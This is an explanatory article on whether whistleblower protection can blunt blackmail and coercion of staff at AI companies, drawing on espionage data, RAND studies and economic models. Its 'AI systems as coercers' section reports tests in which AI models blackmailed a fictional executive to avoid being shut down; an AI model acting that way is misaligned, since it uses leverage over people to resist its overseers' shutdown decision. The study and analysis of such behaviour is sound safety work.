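# Whistleblower protection as a defence against blackmail and coercion of staff at AI and technology companies

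## Insiders, blackmail and protected reporting

Whistleblower protection is the body of law and company policy that forbids employers from punishing people for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. A whistleblower is an insider who makes such a report to someone able to act on it, usually a manager or a regulator. Legislatures wrote these laws mainly to get information out of organisations, but the protections may also make staff harder to blackmail or coerce. Staff at AI and technology companies have access to things that other people badly want, which gives those people a reason to threaten them. If an employee can report a threat without losing her job over it, the threat ought to be less useful to whoever makes it. There is little direct evidence from AI companies on whether this is true, and most of the available evidence comes from older fields such as espionage, security clearances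 and finance.

### Who the insiders are

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or secrets, including contractors. At an AI company, the most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who had the weights could run a model of that kind for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Those models are now old, but developing a model still costs far more than copying one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It also records no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted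 one leading model, arguably two, that had permanently leaked.

Access to AI models varies a lot from job to job. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes what companies should tell regulators about the models they run in-house. It separates people who can only send a model queries from people who can fine-tune it (train it further to change how it behaves) and people who can reach its weights. Companies would give a rough headcount for each tier and say how many staff can use versions with weakened safety filters, which testers need.

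Seniority is a poor guide to who might be coerced. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how someone might build hidden loyalties into a model, points out that junior researchers and engineers work directly on training pipelines, data and weights, and that their actions attract less notice than an executive's. Executives may come under pressure too, especially when a company's models suddenly become much more capable. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who reportedly sabotaged model training, but says little is known about the incident.

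Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes techniques and know-how that are held in code, chat logs, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal. The people worth threatening therefore include researchers, their managers, and former employees, who no longer have access but still remember what they learned. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). If the charge is true, he was trying to capture conversations. OpenAI found no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

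Engineers who run a chatbot, and staff who handle complaints and abuse, may be able to read what users typed, and people tell chatbots a great deal. Safety testers know what a model did in testing, including anything the company left out of its published account. Their knowledge is unusual because the employer may be more anxious about it than anyone else.

### Threats and bribes

Coercion means making someone act or keep silent by threatening them with harm. Blackmail is coercion in which the threat is to reveal something the victim wants kept secret. Extortion, in ordinary usage, means getting money or something else valuable by threats, so a lot of blackmail is also extortion. Security specialists use the word more loosely. In RAND's catalogue of ways to steal model weights, "extortion" covers threats of physical, legal and financial harm, from turning someone in for a small offence to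 kidnapping their relatives. Coercion is therefore the safer general term. The coercer may be a foreign intelligence officer, but may equally be a colleague, a manager, the employer or even an AI system.

An insider who refuses a bribe is no worse off than before the offer, but one who refuses a coercer expects to suffer for it. The coercer's leverage is how much worse off she expects to be if she refuses than if she complies, and a safe way to report might reduce it. The same channel does little about bribery, because an insider who takes a bribe does so for the money, not because she fears refusing.

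ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* describes the trial of Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material, set up his own company and applied to a Chinese government programme that rewards people for bringing research home. Nobody seems to have threatened him, and a reporting channel would probably not have changed what happened.

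Bribes can turn into blackmail, though. Both RAND studies describe how a coercer can create the secret that is then used against the target. The coercer first persuades the target to do something small and improper by suggesting that it hardly matters (the 2024 example is "just copy this file"). The coercer then explains that the act was serious, possibly criminal, and threatens to turn the target in unless they keep cooperating.

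This limits what vetting can do. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary commercial background checks cover criminal records and past employment but miss the debts or foreign contacts that leave a person open to blackmail. They want AI companies to adopt some practices from government clearances, which examine both. That would probably help with vulnerabilities people already have when they are hired, but it cannot detect a compromising email that an employee has not yet sent. This is one argument for the repeated checks that Gekker and colleagues also recommend, and perhaps a better argument for giving employees somewhere to seek help after they have sent such an email.

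### Two situations that look alike

Take two people at an invented AI company.

Ruth maintains the servers that hold the model weights. A man who introduced himself as an investment analyst paid her $1,000 for an hour's conversation about the industry, and afterwards she emailed him one internal planning document because he asked. A month later he tells her she has sold a trade secret, and threatens to send the email and the payment record to her employer and the police unless she copies the weights for him by Friday.

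Owen runs safety tests. He has found that the company's published test results omit a test the model failed badly. When he says he plans to tell a regulator, his manager warns him that he will lose his job and shares, and that the company will sue him for breach of confidence.

Ruth's coercer wants her to misuse her access, while Owen's wants to stop him exposing misconduct. The coercers also have different powers. The analyst threatening Ruth can only tell her employer something that might lead to her dismissal, but Owen's manager can act against him directly. Unlike Owen, Ruth has also done something wrong, if only slightly, so an honest report from her starts with a confession. These differences are easy to miss because both cases involve a frightened employee and a secret, and a hotline sounds like the answer to both.

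Their employers' interests also differ. Ruth's company wants the weights to stay where they are, and presumably Ruth does too. Owen's company, or at least his manager, would prefer that his report did not exist. An internal channel (a route for reports inside the company) is therefore fairly natural for Ruth but risky for Owen, who has more reason to want an external channel (a regulator or other outside body).

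The situations do overlap in one respect. The analyst's scheme fails unless Ruth keeps quiet about him, so as soon as he threatens her, she becomes a potential whistleblower who can report the threat itself. Any case for using whistleblower protection against blackmail starts from this overlap.

### The elements of a whistleblower programme

A whistleblower programme, whether set by statute or company policy, has to settle who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what protection and remedies they have. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sets out most of the usual answers. The paper supports a US bill, so its proposals are advocacy, but its description of these elements is conventional.

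*Who may report.* Employees are the main group, and Wilson and colleagues would add independent contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns. That seems right for AI companies, where a contractor may have the same access as an employee. If a programme excludes contractors, coercers can also see that contractors are the people to approach.

US state laws differ in which reports they protect. California protects reports of illegal acts, while New York also protects reports of serious and specific dangers to public health or safety. The reporter typically needs reasonable cause to believe the allegation, not proof. Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports that a company broke its own public commitments, because a dangerous decision about an AI model may break no law. Owen's discovery could easily fall into that gap.

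A whistleblower can report to someone inside the organisation, to a government body, or to the public, usually through the press. Protection tends to be narrower for public reports. For example, under the US rules that Wilson and colleagues describe, a whistleblower may disclose a trade secret in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but not to a newspaper or a competitor. A report about stolen model weights or a falsified safety test will often involve trade secrets, so whether the whistleblower has any protection can depend on who receives the report.

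A report is protected if the law or a binding policy forbids retaliation against the person who made it. Retaliation includes dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of equity and any other harm done to someone because they reported. The bans that Wilson and colleagues list also forbid employers to adopt rules that prevent reporting, to punish people they merely suspect of being whistleblowers, or to punish anyone for refusing to take part in something illegal.

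A ban on retaliation does little for victims unless they can get their job or money back. In several US industries, victims first complain to the labour department, which can be slow. Wilson and colleagues cite the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, whose retaliation complaint was investigated for nearly four years. They propose letting AI employees go to federal court if they have waited 180 days without a final decision.

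### Stretching the programme to cover Ruth

All five elements fit Owen reasonably well, which is unsurprising given the purpose of whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) groups it with third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as ways to make AI companies more transparent. On that view, protecting Owen lets outsiders learn what he knows. Nobody needs to learn what Ruth knows about the weights, so the purpose of protecting her would be to keep the weights where they are.

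Whistleblower laws also fit Ruth's case badly, because they mostly cover disclosures about the employer and her report is about a stranger. A law that protects reports of any crime might cover hers, but one limited to the employer's own violations would not. The ban on retaliation also binds only the employer, so the analyst can still send his email. Ruth's deadline is Friday, and a lawsuit years later would not help her meet it.

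Ruth's own lapse is probably the biggest difficulty. A rule against punishing people for reporting does not protect them from punishment for their own misconduct, even if they report it themselves. Ruth's company could still dismiss her for leaking the planning document. To be safe, she would need immunity for self-disclosure, a promise not to punish, or to punish less, someone who confesses their own misconduct. None of the seven requirements that Wilson and colleagues list for an ideal law provides this immunity.

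Security specialists have given more thought to people like Ruth, and they recommend reporting channels as a way to protect secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for research secrets, each matched to a stronger attacker. The second level includes "whistleblower reporting and protection", meaning that staff can raise security concerns, including insider abuses, without fear of reprisal. At the fourth, staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must also disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. The levels are cumulative, so the earlier protection should still apply, but it is unclear whether it would cover a person whose disclosure includes her own misconduct. An employee who doubts that it would has a reason to hide the relationship the company wants to know about.

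Other security proposals come closer to Ruth's problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies tell regulators whether they train staff to recognise coercion, and whether employees who think someone is targeting them have a confidential channel. Gekker and colleagues want a culture in which staff report worrying contacts without being asked. These proposals show that the extension is not an eccentric idea, but they rest on expert judgement (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop of twenty specialists) rather than on measurements of what threatened employees do.

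The claim to be tested is that an insider with a safe way to report has less to fear from refusing a coercer. Reporting is safe if the employer does not punish the report, or is lenient about the lapse it reveals, and the coercer does not find out in time to do anything worse. The analyst's threat to Ruth is mostly that he will tell her employer, so he has much less to threaten her with if she can tell her employer first and keep her job. A ban on retaliation with a working remedy makes the warning from Owen's manager less believable.

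Both arguments depend on what the insider expects, so a good policy does not reduce the analyst's leverage if Ruth has never heard of it or does not trust it. Her employer's promise also does not bind the police, and some threats do not depend on what the employer does. RAND's 2024 study notes that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. Reporting such a threat early might get Ruth police protection, but a promise about her job would not remove the threat.

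## How often insiders are coerced, and by whom

Nobody publishes a count of AI and technology company staff who are coerced. The closest evidence is a US Defense Department study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), which compared 209 Americans who committed espionage or a closely related offence between 1947 and 2015. Coercion was the main motive for five of them, all of whom started before 1980.

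Few of these spies acted under threat, which is probably the best single reason to doubt that blackmail is a large part of the insider problem. However, these are only the spies the authorities found, most of them passed on government secrets, and the low number who acted under threat has more than one possible explanation.

### The 209 spies

The cases come from a database that a Defense Department research centre has kept for about 30 years. It covers people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage, people who pleaded guilty to something lesser, such as mishandling classified documents, and people who were never convicted despite clear evidence, for example because they defected, killed themselves or received immunity.

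Coders worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. Just over half of the spies (109) had several motives, so the coders picked a primary one for each and ranked the others. Herbig admits that this was subjective, since the coders did not interview anyone. She also warns that spies tend to excuse themselves after their arrest, and that for some the excuses are the only evidence available.

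The table shows how many people had each motive as their only or primary one, by the period in which they began spying.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

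Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States, and ingratiation means trying to please a friend, relative or handler. Money was the most common motive in every period, but since 1990 divided loyalties have become almost as common.

Coercion looks slightly more common if minor motives count too, affecting seven people in the first period and two in each of the later ones. Herbig reports these as 7%, 2% and 2% of all motives, but many spies had several motives, so the shares of people are higher, at about 10%, 3% and 3%. Over the whole period, coercion played some part for 11 of the 209 people, or roughly one in twenty.

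Even that may be the wrong denominator here. In the most recent group, 60% of the spies volunteered, so nobody needed to threaten them into starting. The other 40%, about 27 people, were recruited. If both of the coerced people were among them, coercion played a part in about 7% of successful recruitments. Foreign intelligence services did 60% of the recruiting, and family and friends did the rest.

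### Why coercion declined

Herbig's explanation is that coercers lost their two usual threats. Until the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, Communist governments could threaten an American's relatives in Eastern Europe. Coercers could also threaten to reveal that someone was gay, but this threat weakened as American law and society grew more accepting.

Herbig says these pressures largely disappeared from the 1990s onwards, but the drop from seven people to two had already happened among those who began spying in the 1980s. The Berlin Wall stood for nearly all of that decade. Something else may have changed earlier, or the drop may be partly chance, which is plausible with numbers this small.

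Still, the explanation is useful because the two threats work differently. An employer can do very little about a threat to someone's relatives in another country. A threat to reveal someone's sexuality weakens once employers and neighbours stop punishing people for being gay. Immunity for self-disclosure is supposed to work on Ruth's secret in the same way, by reducing the harm to her if her employer finds out. Herbig's data are consistent with this mechanism, but seven cases divided between two kinds of threat are a weak test of it.

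Known spies in these data rarely acted because someone threatened their family abroad, which is a common worry about staff at AI companies. Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, at least 31 had foreign relatives, but coercion was the main motive for none of the 67 and a motive at all for only two. Most of those with foreign ties seem to have wanted to help the other country or to make money.

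### What the count leaves out

Herbig's database contains people who spied or tried to. It leaves out insiders who were threatened and refused, whether or not they told the security department, and people who complied but were never detected.

The database of known spies leaves out people who refused, so it can't show how often coercers try. It would contain almost no coerced spies if coercers hardly ever threatened insiders, but also if they did so fairly often and nearly all of the insiders reported it. Reporting channels are nearly irrelevant in the first case and very valuable in the second. Distinguishing the two would require a count of attempts, including failed ones, which companies and security agencies have obvious reasons to keep to themselves.

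Spies on trial, however, have a strong incentive to say that someone forced them, since this makes them look less guilty. This likely biases the recorded number of coerced spies upward. Because that number is still so low, coercion was probably rare among the spies who were caught.

People who start for money and then find they can't stop are harder to classify. Herbig describes a case that resembles Ruth's. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting business, and his only client was a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo. Kuo paid him $800 to $1,500 each for opinion papers on Asia, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong. The friend was a contact in the Chinese government. In 2001 Fondren went back to work for the US military and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing the papers, some of which now contained classified information, while the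 contact pressed Kuo for better material.

Kuo's second source was Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo paid for Bergersen's gambling trips to Las Vegas. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket while Bergersen said he was worried about going to jail.

Herbig attributes both men's spying mainly to money, and her account mentions no threats. But Kuo could easily have ruined either man by exposing him, and both must have known it. A coder working from press reports can record an explicit threat, but would probably code a case with an unspoken one as motivated by money. The true number of people who kept spying partly out of fear is therefore probably higher than 11, though there is no good way to estimate how much higher.

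Professionals may also avoid open threats. Herbig quotes a CIA study that describes good handling as reassuring spies so that they can carry on for as long as possible. The relationship is often intense and personal, at least for the spy. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, sounded hurt and neglected when he wrote to his handlers after they missed a signal. A spy who hates his handler is presumably more likely to make mistakes or turn himself in. Threats may suit a coercer who wants a single file quickly better than one who wants documents for ten years, and stealing model weights is closer to the first case.

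An earlier edition of the study reached much the same conclusion. Secrecy News summarised it in 2008 as showing that money and coercion played a diminishing role. The earlier edition adds little independent support, because 173 of the 209 people were already in the database by then.

Herbig's spies differ from staff at AI companies in ways that could affect how often they are coerced. Of the most recent group, 78% committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, meaning they took government secrets, usually classified, for a foreign government. Many had been through government vetting, which is stricter than the usual commercial checks, so staff at AI companies may be easier to blackmail. AI company staff are also better paid. Since 1990, 68% of Herbig's spies received nothing, and only 12 people made between $10,000 and $100,000. Sums like these would be unlikely to tempt a senior AI researcher,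 and someone who can't afford to bribe her might try a threat instead. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that the low rate of coercion applies to AI companies.

Herbig's data leave out Owen's situation. No espionage database would record a manager threatening an employee to keep him quiet, because the manager isn't recruiting a spy.

### What security specialists expect at AI companies

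Without incident counts to draw on, the main evidence about AI companies is expert opinion. For its study of model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights and classes extortion as human intelligence, along with bribery and placing an agent as a job candidate.

The experts also estimated how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker. RAND gives extortion and bribery identical scores:

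- For amateurs with up to $1,000 and for single professionals with up to $10,000, the chance of success is at most 20%.
- For criminal syndicates with up to $1 million, and for ordinary operations by major state agencies, it is 60–80%.
- For the top-priority operations of the most capable states, it is over 80%.

These high numbers are estimates of how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, which may fall short of obtaining them. The estimates don't cover how often anyone tries. The scores are rounded averages of expert opinions, which varied widely for human intelligence methods, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

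The low score for amateurs is a little surprising, since the same study points out that even minor criminals can threaten someone effectively. Presumably amateurs would find it harder to pick an employee with the right access, tell her what to copy and get the files out before anyone notices.

So Herbig's results and RAND's scores don't contradict each other. Extortion could work most of the time and still be rare if the people capable of it usually have better options. But RAND's identical scores for extortion and bribery look odd beside Herbig's table, where money was the main motive for 25 of the 67 recent spies and coercion for none. Either attackers strongly prefer to pay, or the experts overrate threats. RAND's two examples of extortion don't help to decide, and neither involves an AI company. One is an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence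 officers, and the other concerns Chinese intimidation of exiles.

RAND points out that a coercer who approaches an employee has less to fear from being reported than people tend to assume, because he can pretend to be anyone and invent a story to suit her beliefs. Someone who thinks that AI is advancing too fast might hear from a supposed campaigner who wants to slow it down. If Ruth reports the investment analyst, her company may learn only that a man using a false name approached her. The report would still protect the weights, because the company could restrict her access and she would no longer have to face the threat alone, but it would do little to deter the analyst, who could try the next person on his list.

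The later RAND study, on research secrets, raised the number of methods to 44. Among the human methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction, approaches to former employees, and conversations designed to draw out secrets. The experts at their workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category. It also includes staff accidentally giving away information in casual conversation or at conferences, a major risk that involves no threat. A reporting channel helps little with that, because the employee doesn't know anything has happened.

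Coercing an insider into revealing research secrets may take a weaker threat than coercing her into stealing model weights, because talking is less risky for her than moving an enormous file past the company's controls.

Most of the staff measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend would limit the damage a coerced person can do. The central measure is compartmentalisation, or splitting up secrets so that each person knows only a part. Their third level of protection adds screening of new hires and software that flags unusual behaviour. The fourth prevents anyone from opening the most sensitive material alone, so a coercer would have to control two people, either of whom might report him. Staff in powerful roles must also take holidays while someone else does their job, which makes hidden misuse easier to spot. The fifth level may include living quarters on site.

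The order of these measures is debatable. The duty to disclose relationships that might expose someone to coercion starts only at the fourth level, which is designed to defend against major state agencies. Yet RAND had earlier scored criminal syndicates, the third class of attacker, as equally likely to succeed with extortion. If those scores are roughly right, companies should start asking about coercion at the third level. The whistleblower protection at the second level fills part of the gap, but only for employees who come forward on their own.

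The fourth level also includes a surveillance programme that combines building entries, travel and the content of messages. This might well catch someone acting under threat, but it might also convince an employee who has already made a mistake that the security team is looking for culprits, making her less inclined to ask them for help.

### Known cases at technology companies

The best-known cases at technology companies mostly involve payment. In August 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had received a luxury watch and large payments from a Saudi official who wanted information about the government's critics. Prosecutors also charged a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, who they say looked up thousands of accounts before he left for Saudi Arabia.

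Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer data. The criminals then blackmailed the company rather than the staff, demanding $20 million to keep quiet, and it refused to pay. A safe way to report threats would have given the staff no reason to refuse the bribes.

Governments can also pressure the company itself. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in 2022 that India's government had forced the company to employ its agents, who would have had access to user data. Twitter disputed his account. RAND lists a related method, in which an attacker builds up financial or legal power over an organisation and uses it to demand access. An internal reporting channel is of limited use to an employee who notices this, because the managers who receive the report may be the ones who gave in.

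However, criminals do sometimes threaten ordinary staff directly. In October 2023, Microsoft reported on a group it calls Octo Tempest, which mostly tricks help desks into resetting passwords. In rare cases, its members phoned or texted particular employees, mentioned their home addresses and relatives' names, and threatened violence unless the employees handed over their login details.

These employees could report the threat without confessing to anything, so immunity for self-disclosure would not have helped them. They needed someone to answer the phone at once, cancel the password and call the police. A company that designs its reporting channel only for people like Ruth could easily overlook employees like these.

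### AI systems as coercers

The newest possible coercer is the AI system itself. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In the main blackmail test, a model controlled a fictional company's email account and read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model threatened to reveal the affair.

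Many models blackmailed the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

The blackmail rates in these tests do not estimate how often AI systems blackmail people at work, because the researchers gave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown and placed the secret where it would find it. Some models may also have treated the exercise as a story, though the evidence on this is mixed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was a test (7%), the opposite of what one would expect if it were only acting out a story. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

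The tests do show how easily an AI system could find material for blackmail. A human coercer has to research his targets or trick them into a mistake, as the analyst did with Ruth, but a model that handles a company's email has already read any secrets it contains. But the company can inspect the model's messages and switch it off, so an early report is more useful against an AI system than against a stranger using a false name. The fictional executive would still have to admit to the affair to report the threat. His company could promise not to punish him for it, but could not promise how his wife would react.

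## How a safe way to report changes a blackmailer's leverage

A threatened insider can do what the coercer asks, refuse and say nothing, or refuse and report the threat. A reporting channel reduces the coercer's leverage only if refusing and reporting harms the insider less than refusing and saying nothing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that losing her job over the leaked planning document would do Ruth 100 units of harm, and that the embarrassment in her private life would add another 20. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the analyst will carry out his threat if she refuses. The expected harm from refusing silently is therefore 0.8 × 120, or 96 units.

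Complying also carries risks for Ruth. There is a 20% chance that someone catches her copying the weights, and the penalty is 300, so her expected loss is 60. There is also a 30% chance that the analyst comes back with a demand she won't meet, which would leave her with the same loss of 96 as silent refusal. That adds 28.8. Her total expected loss from complying is 88.8, which is 7.2 less than from silent refusal. That difference is the analyst's leverage, and although it is small, it is enough to make Ruth copy the weights.

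Now suppose her company offers a safe way to report. Reporting does her 10 units of harm through interviews and awkwardness, and the company's promise removes 90% of the harm at work from the analyst's email. He is still 80% likely to send it, but it would now do her only 10 units of harm at work and 20 in private. Her expected harm from reporting is 10 + 0.8 × 30, or 34, which makes it easily her best choice.

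The result depends heavily on what kind of harm she fears. If the analyst had photographs of an affair instead, and all 120 of the harm were private shame, the company's promise would remove none of it. Her expected loss from reporting would be 10 + 0.8 × 120, or 106, and she would comply. But if the police or the company's security team could cut the chance of exposure from 0.8 to 0.2, her expected loss from reporting would be 10 + 0.2 × 120, or 34 again.

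| Situation | Comply | Refuse silently | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harm at work, no protection | 88.8 | 96 | 106 |
| Mostly harm at work, protection removes 90% of it | 88.8 | 96 | 34 |
| All private shame, same protection | 88.8 | 96 | 106 |
| All private shame, and help cuts the risk to 0.2 | 88.8 | 96 | 34 |

Protection can therefore weaken threats to Ruth's job and threats to sue her for breach of contract, because her employer controls both. It weakens a threat of prosecution only if it binds prosecutors too, and it does nothing about threats of violence, threats to her family or threats to reveal something private that she is ashamed of.

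Against those threats, a reporting channel is useful because of the people who answer it. Once the security team has cut off Ruth's access, the coercer can no longer get the weights by hurting her. He might still hurt her out of spite, or do it sooner if he suspects she has reported him, so a probability of 0.2 may be optimistic.

A safe channel also limits how much a coercer can ask for. Without one, Ruth is better off doing what the analyst asks than silently refusing, as long as the task's expected penalty is below 67.2. With one, that limit falls to 5.2, so if the penalty for being caught is 300, the task must carry less than a 2% chance of getting her caught. Copying model weights is far riskier than that, but passing on a staff phone list may not be, so a patient coercer could respond to a good reporting scheme by asking for less.

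This assumes that Ruth believes the promise. If the company dismisses her anyway, she loses the full 100 for certain, because she has told them herself, and her loss from reporting comes to 126. She should then report only if she thinks the company is at least 40% likely to keep its word. That standard doesn't seem very demanding, although frightened people rarely do this kind of arithmetic. The best evidence on whether employers keep such promises comes from security clearances.

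### Why paying invites further demands

The 30% chance that the analyst comes back is probably too low. *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations* (Leppamaki, 1997) models a blackmailer who always comes back because nothing stops him.

In the model, the victim has a secret, and keeping it private is worth something to her in each period, say a month. Each month she decides how much to pay, and then the blackmailer decides whether to reveal the secret. If he does, she loses her privacy for good and he has nothing left to sell. No court will enforce his promise to stay away or keep quiet, and a victim who buys back a videotape can't be sure he hasn't kept a copy.

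If revealing the secret earns the blackmailer nothing, the victim pays nothing. She knows he would rather wait than expose her, because exposing her would take some effort and end his only leverage. This is true even if he begins by announcing a demand.

The outcome changes once somebody else will pay for the secret, such as a tabloid, or an employer that rewards tips. Call that payment R, and let c be what it costs the blackmailer to reveal the secret. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much he values money next month compared with money now. The victim then pays him this amount every month, indefinitely:

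m = (R − c)(1 − δ) / δ

At this price he is indifferent between keeping quiet for m every month and taking m once, then selling the secret. For example, if the outside offer is worth 1,000 after costs and δ is 0.9, she pays about 111 a month, and those payments are worth about 1,111 to him today. He earns more from her than from the outside buyer because he could take a month's payment and then sell, so she has to make his silence worth as much as both together. Paying him 1,000 at once wouldn't help her, since he could demand more the following month.

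The price doesn't depend on how much the victim values her privacy, as long as she values it at more than m. Privacy worth 1,000 a month and privacy worth 500 a month both cost 111 to keep, so protection that only halves the harm of exposure could leave the payments unchanged. Protection stops the payments only when it brings the value of her privacy below that price. A confession can also make the threat empty by removing the buyer, because an employer has no reason to pay for something it already knows.

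The victim often can't tell whether a buyer exists. Leppamaki finds that she should pay if the chance that one does is greater than the price, m, divided by the monthly value of her privacy. With a price of 111 and privacy worth 1,000 a month, she should pay if the chance exceeds about 11%. A blackmailer with no buyer can therefore make money by bluffing. A channel that put Ruth in touch with someone experienced enough to recognise a bluff would help her even if it offered no immunity.

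Leppamaki considers only rational blackmailers and leaves out those who would expose someone at a loss to themselves. His victim also pays in money, and her secret never changes. Ruth would be handing over stolen files, and each theft would give the analyst something worse to reveal. In the worked example, once she has copied the weights, her loss at work from exposure rises from 100 to 300. Silently refusing a second demand then means a loss of 256, while complying means a loss of 136.8 (another 60 for the risk of getting caught, plus 30% of 256). The analyst's leverage is the difference between the two, which has grown from 7.2 to 119.2. A promise that covers the planning document but not the theft would help her little by then. The channel does the most good before she first complies.

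### When reporting is the threat

The main objection to making reports safe and rewarding is that people can use the right to report as a threat. Leppamaki describes a civil servant who takes bribes from a contractor while a colleague looks on. If reporting brings no reward, the colleague stays quiet and gets nothing. If the government offers a reward worth more than the trouble of reporting, the colleague can blackmail the civil servant by selling his silence instead, and the bribery continues unreported.

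Rotating staff can make the reward scheme work when it would otherwise fail. If the colleague is about to move to another post, he will take the civil servant's money and then claim the reward as well. The civil servant can't buy the colleague's silence, so he doesn't take the bribe in the first place.

*Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015) looks for a way to reward reports without creating blackmailers. In the model, a principal owns an organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor monitors the agent. The agent knows whether his ability is high or low. The supervisor sees an imperfect sign of it, and the principal sees only what the agent produces.

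An able agent could pretend to be a weak one and work less, so the principal pays him a premium to be honest about his ability. This premium is larger when the supervisor has reported signs of low ability. So if the supervisor has seen signs of high ability, an able agent would like to bribe her to report signs of low ability instead. The principal wants to prevent this collusion.

A weak agent gains nothing from the false report, so anyone who offers the bribe reveals that he is able. The principal can therefore let the supervisor report that a deal took place. If the agent then tells the principal that he is able, the supervisor receives a bonus that just covers what she loses by breaking the deal, and the agent loses his premium. If he says he is weak, she pays a fine large enough to deter her from guessing. An able agent can see that a bribe would expose him, so he never offers one. This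 ends the collusion at no cost to the principal, who never has to pay the bonus.

The supervisor can now demand money from an agent who has bribed nobody by threatening to report a deal. Her threat is credible even though she doesn't know his ability and risks the fine. The report would hurt a weak agent more, since he would have to produce as much as an able one for the same wage, so she can name a price that only a weak agent will pay. Anyone who refuses has shown that he is able, and she can safely report him and collect the bonus. The people who pay are therefore the weak agents, about whom her report would be wrong in every respect.

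To fix this, Felli and Hortala-Vallve let the agent report the threat. If the supervisor reports a deal, the agent can reply that she blackmailed him. She then loses the bonus and a small part of her salary, while he receives the same amount as if he had not replied. She now does worse by carrying out her threat than by dropping it, so the threat is no longer credible. The agent can't use the new rule against her, because he gains nothing from a false accusation and can make one only after she has reported him.

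This works under fairly strong assumptions:

- The supervisor's information is imperfect. If she already knew for certain that the agent was able, his bribe would tell her nothing new, and preventing collusion would cost the principal money.
- Everyone knows what it costs to break a side deal.
- Courts enforce the principal's contracts, so the principal can't go back on the promised payments.
- People who have nothing to gain either way do what the principal wants, which for the agent means telling the truth about the threat.

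The assumption about people with nothing to gain is probably the weakest. Reporting cost Ruth 10 in the worked example, and a real employee in the agent's position might keep quiet to save himself the trouble. Paying him to reply might solve this, but it would undo the rest of the scheme. An agent who really had bribed his supervisor would accuse her of blackmail whenever she reported him, so she would stop reporting and the bribes would return.

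The repair also works only if the company employs the coercer. An AI company can cut the pay of a manager who threatens to make a false report, but it can't do that to the analyst. The repair wouldn't do much for Owen either, because the model's principal wants to hear the truth and his company may not. It fits best when one employee threatens another with a false accusation. To cover that case, a whistleblower programme should accept reports about people who threaten others with false reports.

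### Leniency as a tool of wrongdoers

Economists studying cartels (groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete) noticed that immunity for self-disclosure can backfire in a related way. Competition authorities offer leniency, meaning a reduced fine or none at all, to cartel members that confess. In *Self-Defeating Antitrust Laws*, Spagnolo (2000) argued that moderate leniency could hold together a cartel that would otherwise collapse in a one-off auction. If one firm cheats on the agreement, the others can punish it by confessing, and leniency makes their threat to do so believable by lowering the fine they would face.

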